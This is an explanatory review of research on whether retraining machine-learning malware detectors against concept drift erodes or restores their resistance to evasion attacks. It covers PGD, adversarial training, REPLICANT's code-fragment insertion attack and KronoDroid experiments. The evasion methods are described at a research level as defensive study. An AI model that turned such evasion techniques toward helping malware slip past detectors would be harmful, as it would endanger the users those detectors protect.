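# Do Updates for Concept Drift Preserve the Adversarial Robustness of Detectors?

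## Detectors, drift, updates and evasion attacks

A malware detector is a classifier that labels a file malicious or benign by comparing a score with a threshold. Antivirus companies use machine learning to train these detectors on large collections of labeled files, because analysts cannot read new files nearly as fast as they arrive. According to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft alone reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025. Spam filters and network intrusion detectors work on the same principle.

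Malware detectors lose accuracy as software changes from month to month, so their owners have to update them. Malware authors also alter their files to evade detection. Researchers have studied both problems for many years, but mostly in separate papers. Few have asked whether an update that restores a detector's accuracy makes it easier or harder to evade.

### From a file to a verdict

A classifier needs a fixed-length list of numbers, but a program is a string of bytes of any length. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) writes the conversion as a feature mapping φ, which turns a program z into a vector x = φ(z). For example, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset whose mapping turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These cover how often each byte value occurs, which of 76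 telling text patterns the file contains, the sizes and pointers in its headers, the details of its digital signature, and the warnings that parsing software gives if the file is malformed. Such features are static, meaning they can be extracted without running the program. Behavioural features come from running the program in an isolated environment and logging what it does. They take longer to collect, but Saul and colleagues point out that a malware author can disguise a file's bytes much more easily than its behaviour.

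The classifier computes a score from the vector, and the detector flags the file as malicious if the score exceeds a threshold. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard model built from decision trees on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It detected 94.48% of the malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside its false alarm rate.

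Practitioners fix the false-positive rate first because benign files far outnumber malicious ones. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) gives a ratio of about 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network. At that ratio, a detector with the rates just quoted would raise 0.8 false alarms for every 0.94 correct ones, so nearly half its alarms would be wrong. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the 0.8 false alarms to 0.08. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that users who get too many false alarms lose trust in the system and ignore its warnings. Practitioners usually choose a tolerable rate and adjust the threshold until the model meets it, as *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*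 (2020) describes.

There is no agreed false positive rate for malware detectors. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) found that most work that addresses the issue achieves between 0.1% and 1%, and Joyce and colleagues note that many tasks need less than 0.1%. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, report results at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, setting each model's threshold on benign files held back from training. An updated model produces different scores, so its owner has to set the threshold again. The verdict on a malicious file can then change even if the file's score has not.

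### Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in the data a detector receives, or in how that data relates to the labels. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) defines the two cases in terms of probability. In virtual drift, the feature distribution P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the features, stays the same. In real drift, P(y|x) changes, and the old boundary between malicious and benign is no longer correct. Malware data commonly show both at once.

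*Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (Li, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how concept drift defeats a detector. Malware authors often pack their programs, which hides the real code. The disassembled listing of a packed file may consist mostly of directives that reserve storage space. A neural network trained on many such files can learn to treat long runs of these directives as a sign of malware. When later malware contains fewer of them and more ordinary calls to the operating system, the network labels it benign. It may also flag a harmless program whose developer used a packing tool.

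Drift can degrade a detector quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period, using a collection of about a million apps and training on those from 2013 and 2014. Their best model's F1 score was 0.975 on held-out months of those same years, 0.595 on 2016–2017 and 0.472 on 2018–2025, although scores partly recovered for apps from 2019 to 2022. The decline came almost entirely from missed malware. The share of malicious apps that the model missed rose from under 2% to 64%, while its false-positive rate fell slightly.

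Windows detectors seem to age more slowly, at least on commonly used datasets. Saul and colleagues saw a static classifier's F1 fall from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. Joyce and colleagues found little loss over their 12 test weeks, except on malware families (groups of related samples) that the training data lacked. But in the Windows malware that Li, Akil and Bertino collected during 2024, 27% to 50% of each month's families had been absent the month before.

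Some drift has nothing to do with detectors, as when platforms add functions or developers of benign apps release updates. Other drift comes from evasion. The Android trojan SoumniBot, which Haque and colleagues cite, obfuscates its manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components. Many detectors take their features from this file. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of roughly 70 antivirus products flagged at first, and their own classifiers also performed poorly on them. Once analysts label such files, the files enter the next training set like any others, so past evasion becomes part of the drift that updates address.

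Experimenters therefore distinguish natural drift from attack by the source of the change. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* treats change already present in a dated collection of apps as natural drift, and changes that the experimenter makes to test inputs after training as attacks. The distinction is less clear outside experiments, but it matters because a detector trained on last year's evasive malware may handle it well and still fail against changes designed against its current weights.

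### Ways to update a detector

An update is any retraining or fine-tuning of a deployed detector on newer data. The detector's owners must decide when to update it. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a statistical test indicated drift. Over 400 experiments, retraining only when the test indicated drift was nearly as accurate as retraining at fixed intervals and required far fewer retrained models.

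The simplest way to update a detector is to train a new model from scratch on all the data, old and new, which is called a cold start. A warm start, or fine-tuning, continues training from the old model's weights. Chen and colleagues found that warm starts could do significantly better for neural networks. They suspected the reason was imbalance, because a few new labelled samples have little influence among many old ones unless training concentrates on them. Li, Iyengar and colleagues found neither procedure good enough when new labels are very scarce.

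Both may assume more storage and computing time than a company has. An antivirus vendor can receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, as Chen and colleagues note, and must eventually retire old ones. Training only on new samples causes forgetting, a loss of average performance on earlier data. Continual learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to prevent forgetting when data arrive in sequence and access to earlier data is limited. One remedy is replay, which stores old samples and mixes them into each new round of training. Haque and colleagues report that in the first study of continual learning on malware, replay resisted forgetting better than the alternatives.

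Another remedy needs no stored samples and instead penalises changes to the weights. Training then minimises something like

L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ cᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where L_new is the loss on the new data, θ stands for the model's weights, cᵢ measures how much the i-th weight mattered for the earlier data, and λ sets how strongly to hold the old values in place. A large λ protects what the model could do before, at some cost in adapting to what is new.

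Active learning selects which new samples experts should label. A common rule is to pick the files the current model is least certain about. In a seven-year Android test by Chen and colleagues, a classifier without updates missed 38% of malware on average. With experts labelling 200 apps a month, the best earlier selection method reduced this to 14%, and Chen and colleagues' method reduced it to 9%. The selected samples can then be used in a cold start, a warm start or replay. Domain adaptation trains on older labelled data (the source) together with newer data that has few labels (the target), so that the model's internal features are similar for both. AdvDA, the detector by Li, Iyengar and colleagues, uses domain adaptation.

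In their standard forms, all these procedures are designed to label files correctly as they are. None includes a loss term for files altered to evade the model.

### Evasion attacks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training, for instance by planting samples in the data. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model, here a malicious file that the detector should catch. NIST also distinguishes attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights, a strong assumption that researchers make to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs.

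Attacks also differ in what they change. A feature-space attack changes the feature vector x by some δ so that the classifier labels x + δ benign. A program-level attack, which Pierazzi and colleagues call a "problem-space" attack, changes the program z itself and must leave it working. An attacker generally can't compute the best δ and then build the matching program, because for software the mapping φ generally has no inverse. The altered vector may not match any program. For example, it might have a higher count of every byte value but the same file size. Editing a program also changes features that the attacker did not mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

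Pierazzi and colleagues list four things to specify for any program-level attack: which transformations the attacker can use, how to test that the program still behaves as it did, whether the result would look plausible to a human inspector, and whether the changes survive routine cleaning such as removing dead code. These requirements make attacks harder but still practical. Working with 170,000 Android apps, they evaded both a well-known detector, DREBIN, and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes on average per altered app.

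The standard feature-space attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a repeated step:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

L is the model's loss for an input with true label y, and its gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each feature to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α is the step size. The projection Π then brings the result back inside a permitted set S around the original input, usually the inputs whose features each differ from the original by at most a fixed amount ε. For a malicious file, raising the loss pushes the score towards benign. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and kept reaching similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients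 would do much better.

That evidence comes from images, where a small ε also has a natural meaning, since a person cannot see the change. Programs have no such limit, because a program's author can add a great deal to a file without changing what it does. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on feature changes is less relevant to program-level attacks.

### Adversarial training, and a second use of the word

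Adversarial training prepares a model for an attack by training it on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues pose it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the worst permitted change to each training input. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep the average loss small under those changes (E denotes the average over the data). In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and then fits the model to the altered inputs. The networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. If a malware author can make changes outside S, a small worst-case loss gives no assurance against them. A hardened detector is one that has been through adversarial training or another robustness defence.

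"Adversarial" has an unrelated meaning in work on drift, where the adversary is a network used in training and nobody alters inputs to evade a detector. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) pairs a feature extractor with this adversary, a second network that predicts which of two datasets an input came from. During training, the gradient from the second network passes back to the feature extractor with its sign reversed, so the extractor shifts towards features on which the two datasets look alike.

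Li, Iyengar and colleagues use adversarial domain adaptation to align old malware with new, but they call that part of their method "Adversarial Training (AT)". A reader who knows the term from Mądry and colleagues could easily think the detector was trained against evasion, which it was not. Both methods are called adversarial because they solve min-max problems, but Mądry's maximises over changes to the input, while domain adaptation maximises over the weights of a second network. It is clearer to reserve "adversarial training" for training on attacked inputs and to call the alignment of old and new data "adversarial domain adaptation".

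### The comparison that would answer the question

Adversarial robustness is a detector's ability to stay correct under a specified attack of a specified strength. Adversarial accuracy measures this as the share of attacked inputs that the detector labels correctly. Li, Akil and Bertino define attack success rate as the share of malicious files that evade the detector once attacked, counting only files it detected before the attack. Making a detector more robust can lower its clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered inputs that it labels correctly. Malware papers often report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate instead of clean accuracy.

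An update can improve adversarial accuracy while making the attack success rate worse. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and an attack gets 180 of those through. The attack success rate is 20%, and adversarial accuracy on the malicious files is 72%, assuming that files missed before the attack stay missed. After an update, the detector catches 950 files and the attack gets 209 of them through. Adversarial accuracy rises to 74.1%, but the attack success rate also rises, to 22%. The updated detector stops more attacked malware overall because it detects more malware in the first place, even though the attack succeeds on a larger share of the files it detects.

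Testing whether an update preserves robustness requires comparing the same detector before and after the update, with both thresholds set for the same false-positive rate. Each version faces the same attack at the same strength on the same malicious files, with the alterations worked out afresh for each version. If the attack succeeds more often after the update, the update has reduced robustness. Reusing files altered against the old version would show only whether old evasions still work, and an update can block all of them while leaving new ones just as easy to find.

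## The view that updates erode robustness

On this view, each ordinary update makes a hardened detector less resistant to evasion, even while its accuracy on unaltered files improves. The best evidence comes from *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which hardened seven Android malware detectors and then updated them every month. Attacks that almost never got past the hardened detectors succeeded on about a fifth of the malware after the monthly updates. The view also rests on a simple point about training, which a detector with four features can illustrate.

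### How a more accurate detector can be easier to evade

An ordinary update computes its loss only on unaltered files. This loss does not limit how fast the detector's score drops when someone alters a file, so training can make the drop steeper whenever that helps separate malicious files from benign ones.

Suppose a detector computes the score w·x + b from four features and flags a file if the score is above zero. An attacker can move each feature up or down by at most 0.3. The most damaging choice is to lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one, which leaves a score of

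w·x + b − 0.3 Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The attack lowers the score of every file by 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights. The table gives the scores of a malicious file with features (1, 1, 1, 1) and a benign file with features (0, 1, 1, 1) before an update, after it, and after an alternative update that does equally well on the unaltered malicious file.

| | Before | After the update | After an alternative update |
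|---|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5, 1) | (2.1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Constant b | −1 | −2.9 | −1 |
| Benign file | 0.5 (false alarm) | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Malicious file, unaltered | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Malicious file, attacked | 0.4 (detected) | −0.1 (missed) | 0.47 (detected) |

The update improves the detector on unaltered files by removing a false alarm and raising the malicious file's score. But the absolute weights now add up to 4 instead of 2, so the attack lowers the score by 1.2 instead of 0.6, and the malicious file evades detection. An attacker now needs to move every feature by only 0.275 to bring the score down to zero, compared with 0.5 before the update.

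The loss on unaltered files does not reflect this drop in robustness. With the common logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^−score) for a malicious file, the new weights lower the loss on the unaltered file from 0.31 to 0.29 but raise it on the attacked file from 0.51 to 0.74. Adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked files, so it would have penalised the new weights. An ordinary update minimises the loss on unaltered files, so it favours them, even if adversarial training produced the original weights.

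The last column shows that the damage is avoidable. The alternative update also removes the false alarm and gives the malicious file the same score of 1.1, but leaves the detector slightly more robust than before. The ordinary loss on the malicious file is the same under both updates, so it does not favour either one. The example therefore proves that an update can erode robustness while accuracy rises, but not that updates usually do.

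The effect of an update also depends on the attack. Suppose the attacker can't nudge every feature but can erase a few, setting them from 1 to 0. Evading the original detector takes two erasures, while evading either updated version takes only one, because so much of the score now comes from the first feature. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) shows that, for linear detectors of this kind, the score lost per changed feature can't exceed the largest absolute weight. A detector with many small, even weights therefore forces the attacker to change more features. The paper proposes Sec-SVM, a linear detector trained to keep every weight between a fixed lower and upper bound. An upper bound of 0.5 would have prevented both updates in the table.

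A neural network does not have one fixed weight per feature, but for small changes the gradient of its score acts as a set of weights. The attack lowers the score by roughly 0.3 times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives at the attacked file. Training on unaltered files determines the scores of those files but constrains the gradients around them only loosely.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) puts the point as an identity:

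robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that the attack can push across the decision boundary. An ordinary update is designed to reduce only natural error. In the earlier example of 1,000 malicious files, the update cut natural error from 10% to 5%, while boundary error rose from 18% to 20.9%.

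Some theory suggests that ordinary training favours fragile solutions. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses small two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on data for which robust networks exist. The trained networks tend to merge many separate, fairly robust features into one average, which separates the classes well but can be overturned by small changes to the input. The proof covers only simple artificial data, which is very different from the data used in malware detection. Experiments with image models suggest the same tendency. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks that had not been hardened against attack. On one dataset, robustness rose to about 25% and then fell to about 10% as accuracy settled near 90%.

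### Seven detectors, hardened and then updated

McFadden and colleagues tested seven hardened malware detectors directly, using Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 Android apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. About 10% of the apps are counted as malware because at least two of the antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged them. The detectors are two linear models (one of them Sec-SVM), a random forest and four neural networks, including the classifier that Chen and colleagues built for their active-learning study. The team trained each detector on apps from 2021 and, separately, on apps from 2022, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

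Their attack, also called REPLICANT, is a program-level attack that adds code fragments from benign apps to a malicious app and removes nothing, so the malicious behaviour stays intact. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) selects the fragments. The team computed in advance how each fragment changes an app's features, so it could score the attacks without building every altered app. In the white-box version, the policy learns from the target detector's scores. In the black-box version, it learns on a substitute detector and receives only "malicious" or "benign" from the real target, with at most 20 queries per file. Against detectors without hardening, the black-box attack succeeded on 78.8% of the malware, averaged over 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. It succeeded on 96.6% when the two detectors shared a design and a feature set.

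To harden the detectors, the team ran 15 rounds of adversarial training. In each round they trained a new white-box policy against the current detector, added the altered malware it produced to the training set and retrained the detector. A new white-box policy trained against the hardened detectors succeeded on 9.9% of the malware on average, ranging from 1.9% for the random forest to 18.2% for Chen and colleagues' classifier. APG, an older white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that the hardening had not used, succeeded on 16.3%. Hardening initially lowered the average F1, from 0.804 to 0.748 in the first month of testing.

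An owner could not keep using such a detector without updating it. Detectors without hardening, trained on apps from 2021, missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022 and 95.0% of the malware from 2024. Hardened detectors aged slightly better, but not enough to matter in practice. So McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of running a detector from 2022 to 2024. When they used active learning, they labelled 400 apps a month.

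For each arrangement, they tracked F1 and attack success rate month by month. They summarised each metric as the area under its curve, which amounts to an average over the months, and then averaged the results for the two training years. The table gives the means over all seven detectors.

| | F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
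| Active learning alone | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training alone | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The main evidence for erosion is the difference between the third and fourth rows. Both start with the same hardened detectors and use the same attacks over the same months, and only the updates differ. Without updates, the white-box attack success rate stays at 0.1%, so drift in the malware did not by itself make the attacks work. With updates, it averages 19.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way, so the rise is clearly real. The black-box success rate rises by almost the same amount.

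An average over several months doesn't show how the attack success rate changed during that time. If the rate climbed steadily from near zero as the updates accumulated, an average of 19.4% would mean close to 39% by the end. If it jumped with the first update and then stayed level, later updates did little further harm. A detector's owner would need to respond differently in each case, because occasional re-hardening could keep the damage from steady erosion small, while an early jump means that even one ordinary update does substantial harm.

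In the first two rows, active learning slightly lowered attack success on detectors without hardening, from 99.9% to 98.2% in the white-box case and from 93.9% to 88.5% in the black-box case. Those detectors had almost no robustness to lose. The results support the view that ordinary updates undo hardening, but not the broader view that updates make every detector easier to evade.

### What robust active learning changes

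The last row of the table shows McFadden and colleagues' remedy, robust active learning, which adds one round of adversarial training to every monthly update. The team takes the malware collected that month, trains a new white-box policy against the detector, and adds the resulting altered malware to the update set, along with the 400 newly labelled apps. In the four-feature example, this amounts to including the attacked file's score of −0.1 in the loss, which penalizes the weights that produce it.

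White-box success then averaged 0.6%. This was slightly but statistically significantly worse than the 0.1% for adversarial training alone, though still a small fraction of 19.4%. F1 was 0.490, not significantly different from the 0.498 for active learning alone.

Ordinary updates seem to have reduced robustness because nothing in their loss function protected it, not because adapting to new malware required the reduction. If it had, detectors that kept their robustness should have adapted less well, but the robust updates gave a slightly higher F1 than ordinary updates to hardened detectors (0.490 against 0.479). The four-feature example fits this explanation, since a harmless update was available there too.

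However, the remedy both re-exposes the detector to the attack and extends the hardening to malware families that appeared after the original hardening. We cannot tell from the five arrangements how much each effect contributes. Mixing only the old altered files into each update could settle this, and the owner would not have to train a new attack policy every month.

A later study, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), reports a related test. It isn't independent confirmation, because all three authors also worked on REPLICANT and they again used Hypercube and 400 labels a month. In one experiment, they altered every malicious app with a white-box attack before the monthly selection of apps for labelling, so that altered malware entered the updates. Their detectors had no earlier adversarial training. When altered files stayed out of the updates, the attack's success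 rate was 100% against DRMD (a neural detector trained by reinforcement learning), DeepDrebin (a plain neural network) and the original linear Drebin detector. Including altered files lowered the rate to 26.0% for DRMD and 55.4% for DeepDrebin, but it stayed at 100% for Drebin.

Including altered files in updates can therefore build robustness, but how much depends heavily on the detector. Herzog and colleagues' figures are also far above the 0.6% for robust active learning. Part of the gap may come from the many altered versions of each file that McFadden and colleagues' method generates, or from their earlier hardening. Another part comes from the tests, because Herzog and colleagues attacked each month's detector afresh and McFadden and colleagues did not.

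### What renewed attacks would show

In the month-by-month comparison, McFadden and colleagues used attack policies trained on the original period and never retrained them. The policies still selected fragments separately for each malicious app, so this was a harder test than replaying old altered files. Elsewhere in the study, policies transferred to unfamiliar detectors succeeded on 78.8% of the malware, compared with 43.3% for files altered against one detector and sent unchanged to another. But a fixed policy cannot exploit weaknesses that an update creates. The label "white-box" also becomes misleading once the updates start, because it describes the access used to train the policy, not access to the current weights. That may be why the white-box and black-box figures in the fourth row are so close.

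Testing with a fixed policy can miss much of a hardened detector's vulnerability. On hardened detectors without updates, the fixed white-box policy succeeded on 0.1% of the malware, while a newly trained white-box policy succeeded on 9.9% and APG on 16.3%. The two experiments summarise their results differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Presumably the fixed policies learned against the detectors before hardening, and hardening then blocked specifically what those policies tended to do.

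Renewed attacks would therefore raise the figures in every row that has room to rise. An attacker can always fall back on the old policy, so a capable attacker could achieve at least 19.4% against the hardened and updated detectors. This floor is little help in estimating the size of the erosion. If renewed attacks did no better than 19.4%, robustness would have slipped by only about three points from the 16.3% that APG achieved before any update. If they did as well as they do against unhardened detectors, the loss would be close to 80 points.

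The closest available evidence suggests a large loss of robustness but isn't conclusive. Herzog and colleagues ran a new APG attack every month against detectors updated by active learning, including all seven designs from REPLICANT. The attack succeeded on 100% of the detected malware for six of the seven designs, and on 64.4% for RAMDA, a neural detector designed with evasion in mind. None of these detectors had gone through adversarial training of the kind McFadden and colleagues used, so the results show that monthly updates with clean data don't create robustness against a renewed attack, but not how quickly such updates destroy existing robustness. Neither study ran a new attack on a hardened detector after each of its updates.

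Sec-SVM, one of the six, keeps its limits on the weights through every update. It still failed completely, because those limits were too loose for an attacker who could add up to 100 code fragments and so change many features at once.

Herzog and colleagues did find limits strict enough to stop attacks that only add code. In a monotone detector, adding a feature can never lower the score, and training enforces this at every update. Five such detectors let no attacked malware through in any month. The constraint reduced their accuracy, because a monotone detector can't use benign features as evidence that a file is harmless. The best of them, MalSets, had an F1 of 0.384 without attacks, compared with 0.481 for a similar model without the constraint. These detectors are an exception to the erosion view, but the mechanism behind that view predicts the exception, because updates can't remove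 robustness that the model's structure guarantees. The guarantee does not cover attacks that remove or disguise malicious features.

Attackers can also obtain new code fragments, which the month-by-month comparison leaves out. In a separate experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the available fragments, then gave a newly trained attacker the other half in stages. The attacker's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% while the detectors stayed unchanged. Over three years, a real attacker would probably find fragments that the defender never used. Robust active learning drew on the same collection of fragments as the attacks it faced, so its 0.6% is probably optimistic too. Against an attacker with new fragments, a hardened detector could lose most of its protection whether or not its owner updated it.

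The attack success rate also calls for caution because it counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack. A hardened detector without updates misses most new malware, and the cases it still catches may be the most blatant ones, which are hard to disguise. An updated detector also catches subtler malware that lies nearer the decision boundary. In their main tests, McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that all seven detectors caught. This makes comparisons between designs fair, but it would make the comparison between updated and unchanged detectors fair only if both were tested on the same files.

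Suppose a hardened detector catches 250 new malicious files, and no attack gets any of them past it. After updates it catches 500, and attacks get 97 of them (19.4%) through. If all 97 are among the extra 250, the detector is still robust on the files it caught before, and the updates have only failed to extend that robustness to the malware it now also catches. If many of the 97 are among the original 250, robustness has eroded in the full sense.

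## The view that updates preserve or restore robustness

McFadden and colleagues measured what updates do to detectors that they had already hardened. For an unhardened detector, the opposite view is more natural, that updating should help because an old detector is easier to evade than a new one. Drift moves new malware closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller alteration is enough to hide it. An update also changes the model, so alterations that an attacker developed against the old version may stop working. And the new training data include recent evasive files that the detector can learn from.

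### How an update can widen the margin

The original four-feature detector can also show the effect of drift. It had weights of 0.5 and a constant of −1, and it detected the malicious file (1, 1, 1, 1) even under an attack that lowered every score by 0.6.

Suppose later malware no longer has the fourth feature. A file with features (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 0.5, and the detector still catches it. But the attack now lowers the score to −0.1, so the file evades detection. Drift has made the detector easier to evade without causing errors on unaltered malware.

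Suppose an update changes the weights to (1.1, 0.35, 0.35, 0.2) and leaves the constant unchanged. The weights still add up to 2, so the attack still lowers every score by 0.6. The new malware scores 0.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it, so the detector catches it either way. The update also removes the false alarm on the benign file (0, 1, 1, 1), which now scores −0.1.

An update can therefore strengthen robustness by raising the scores of new malware, so that an attack has to lower them further to evade detection, but it can also weaken robustness by making the scores fall faster under attack. According to the erosion view, the faster fall matters more, while the view in this section is that the higher starting scores do. Only experiments can show which is right for real detectors.

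### Twelve years of Android apps

The main evidence that age makes detectors easier to evade comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, a study from May 2026. It uses KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps dated from 2008 to 2020, with records of about 78,000 apps on real devices and about 64,000 in an emulator. The 166 static features record whether an app requests particular permissions and declares particular intents (messages that apps use to request actions). The dynamic features record how many times the app makes each of 288 system calls while running.

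The researchers trained seven types of classifier: random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours, a convolutional neural network and three kinds of recurrent network. In the same-year scheme, they trained on one year's apps and tested on held-out apps from that year. In the cross-year scheme, they also trained on a single year's apps but tested on later years without updating the model. In the expanding-window scheme, they trained on all apps up to a given year and tested on later ones. Because an expanding window changes both the amount and the age of the training data, they added two controls. One trained on a sample from the whole history, meant to be no larger than a single year's training set, and the other trained on only the latest three years.

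To attack the detectors, the researchers trained a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, on data from the same period as each detector. They computed alterations against this surrogate, then tried the altered feature vectors on the seven target detectors. One attack, FGSM, takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs, much like one step of PGD. The other, SPSA, estimates the gradient by comparing losses at random nearby points. After each attack, feasibility rules made the result a valid feature vector by requiring each permission to be present or absent and each system-call count to be a whole number within one of the original.

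The study's main metric is RobustDrop. If AA(t, t′) is the adversarial accuracy on apps from year t′ of a model whose training data end in year t, then

RobustDrop(t, t′) = AA(t, t) − AA(t, t′)

A model that labels 70% of attacked apps correctly in its own year and 55% four years later has a RobustDrop of 15 percentage points.

RobustDrop rose with the gap between training and testing. For FGSM attacks on models that were not updated, the rank correlation between the two was 0.76 for static features and 0.68 for dynamic features in the emulator, and 0.69 and 0.56 on real devices. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger drop.) The p-values, from 0.003 to 0.046, are consistent with correlations calculated over 13 points, one for each gap from zero to twelve years. Only a model trained on apps from 2008 can have a gap of twelve years, so at the longest gaps,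 the effect of the gap is hard to separate from the effect of training on the earliest apps.

The study concludes that cumulative retraining narrows the loss of robustness without closing it. The table gives its FGSM results for static features.

| Apps run on | Training data | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate | RobustDrop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 |
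| Emulator | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 3.6 |
| Emulator | All years, smaller sample | 80.5% | 53.9% | 28.8% | 6.8 |
| Emulator | Latest three years | 80.7% | 50.8% | 29.8% | 10.5 |
| Real device | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 |
| Real device | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 |
| Real device | All years, smaller sample | 86.5% | 64.2% | 18.8% | 3.6 |
| Real device | Latest three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% | 6.8 |

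With all years in the training set, RobustDrop shrank to 3.6 points in the emulator and 1.4 points on real devices. The smaller sample on real devices is the best evidence that variety helped and not just volume. It contained 3,747 apps, as many as the single-year training set, and adversarial accuracy was still 4.6 points higher. (In the emulator the sample was larger than the single-year set, 3,668 apps against 2,220, so that control is less clean.)

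Retraining on all years worsened results for dynamic features. In the emulator, clean accuracy fell from 74.3% to 60.5%, adversarial accuracy fell from 72.8% to 57.2%, and RobustDrop grew from 18.0 to 22.7 points. The changes on real devices were smaller but in the same direction. The researchers suggest that older samples can dilute what a model learns about recent apps.

### Accuracy or robustness?

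RobustDrop can reflect either a more effective attack or more mistakes on unaltered apps, since both lower adversarial accuracy. Suppose a detector labels 95% of apps correctly in its first year and 80% some years later, and an attack overturns a fifth of its correct verdicts each time. Adversarial accuracy falls from 76% to 64%, so RobustDrop is 12 points even though the attack is no more effective.

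Something close to this happened with dynamic features. FGSM could change each system-call count by at most one, so it overturned only 0.2% to 0.3% of the single-year models' correct classifications. Adversarial accuracy was therefore almost the same as clean accuracy (72.8% against 74.3% in the emulator), and the correlations of 0.68 and 0.56 mostly reflect ordinary ageing.

Static features are a fairer test, since FGSM still changed four or five permissions or intents per app under the feasibility rules. The study also reports the ratio of the attack success rate in later years to the rate in the model's own year. For static features and models without updates, the median ratio was 1.015 in the emulator and 0.999 on real devices, so the attack typically overturned about the same share of correct verdicts whether the model was old or fresh. These medians give little support to the general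 claim that a stale detector is easier to evade. However, for models trained on the earliest years, the attack success rate did rise with age, and adversarial accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy in several settings.

Retraining did not make the attack less effective either. By the paper's own figures, the attack succeeded more often against models retrained with an expanding window than against the controls, which were left alone, in all four settings. With static features, the success rate rose from 22.2% to 25.6% in the emulator and from 18.2% to 23.6% on real devices. With dynamic features, it rose from 0.3% to 3.1% and from 0.2% to 2.6%, respectively. The paper's text contradicts these figures, saying that the expanding window reduced attack success.

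RobustDrop can also shrink without a gain in robustness, because it is measured against each training scheme's own same-year baseline. A scheme that starts out less robust can therefore show a smaller drop. On real devices with static features, the expanding window cut RobustDrop by 8.2 points but raised adversarial accuracy by only 1.9 points. A lower baseline probably accounts for much of the difference.

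Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Adversarial accuracy can't be lower than clean accuracy minus the attack success rate, and the same is true of their averages. The first row's adversarial accuracy should therefore be at least 58.5%, but it is 49.8%. The entries may be medians, in which case the figures in one row can come from different models and years.

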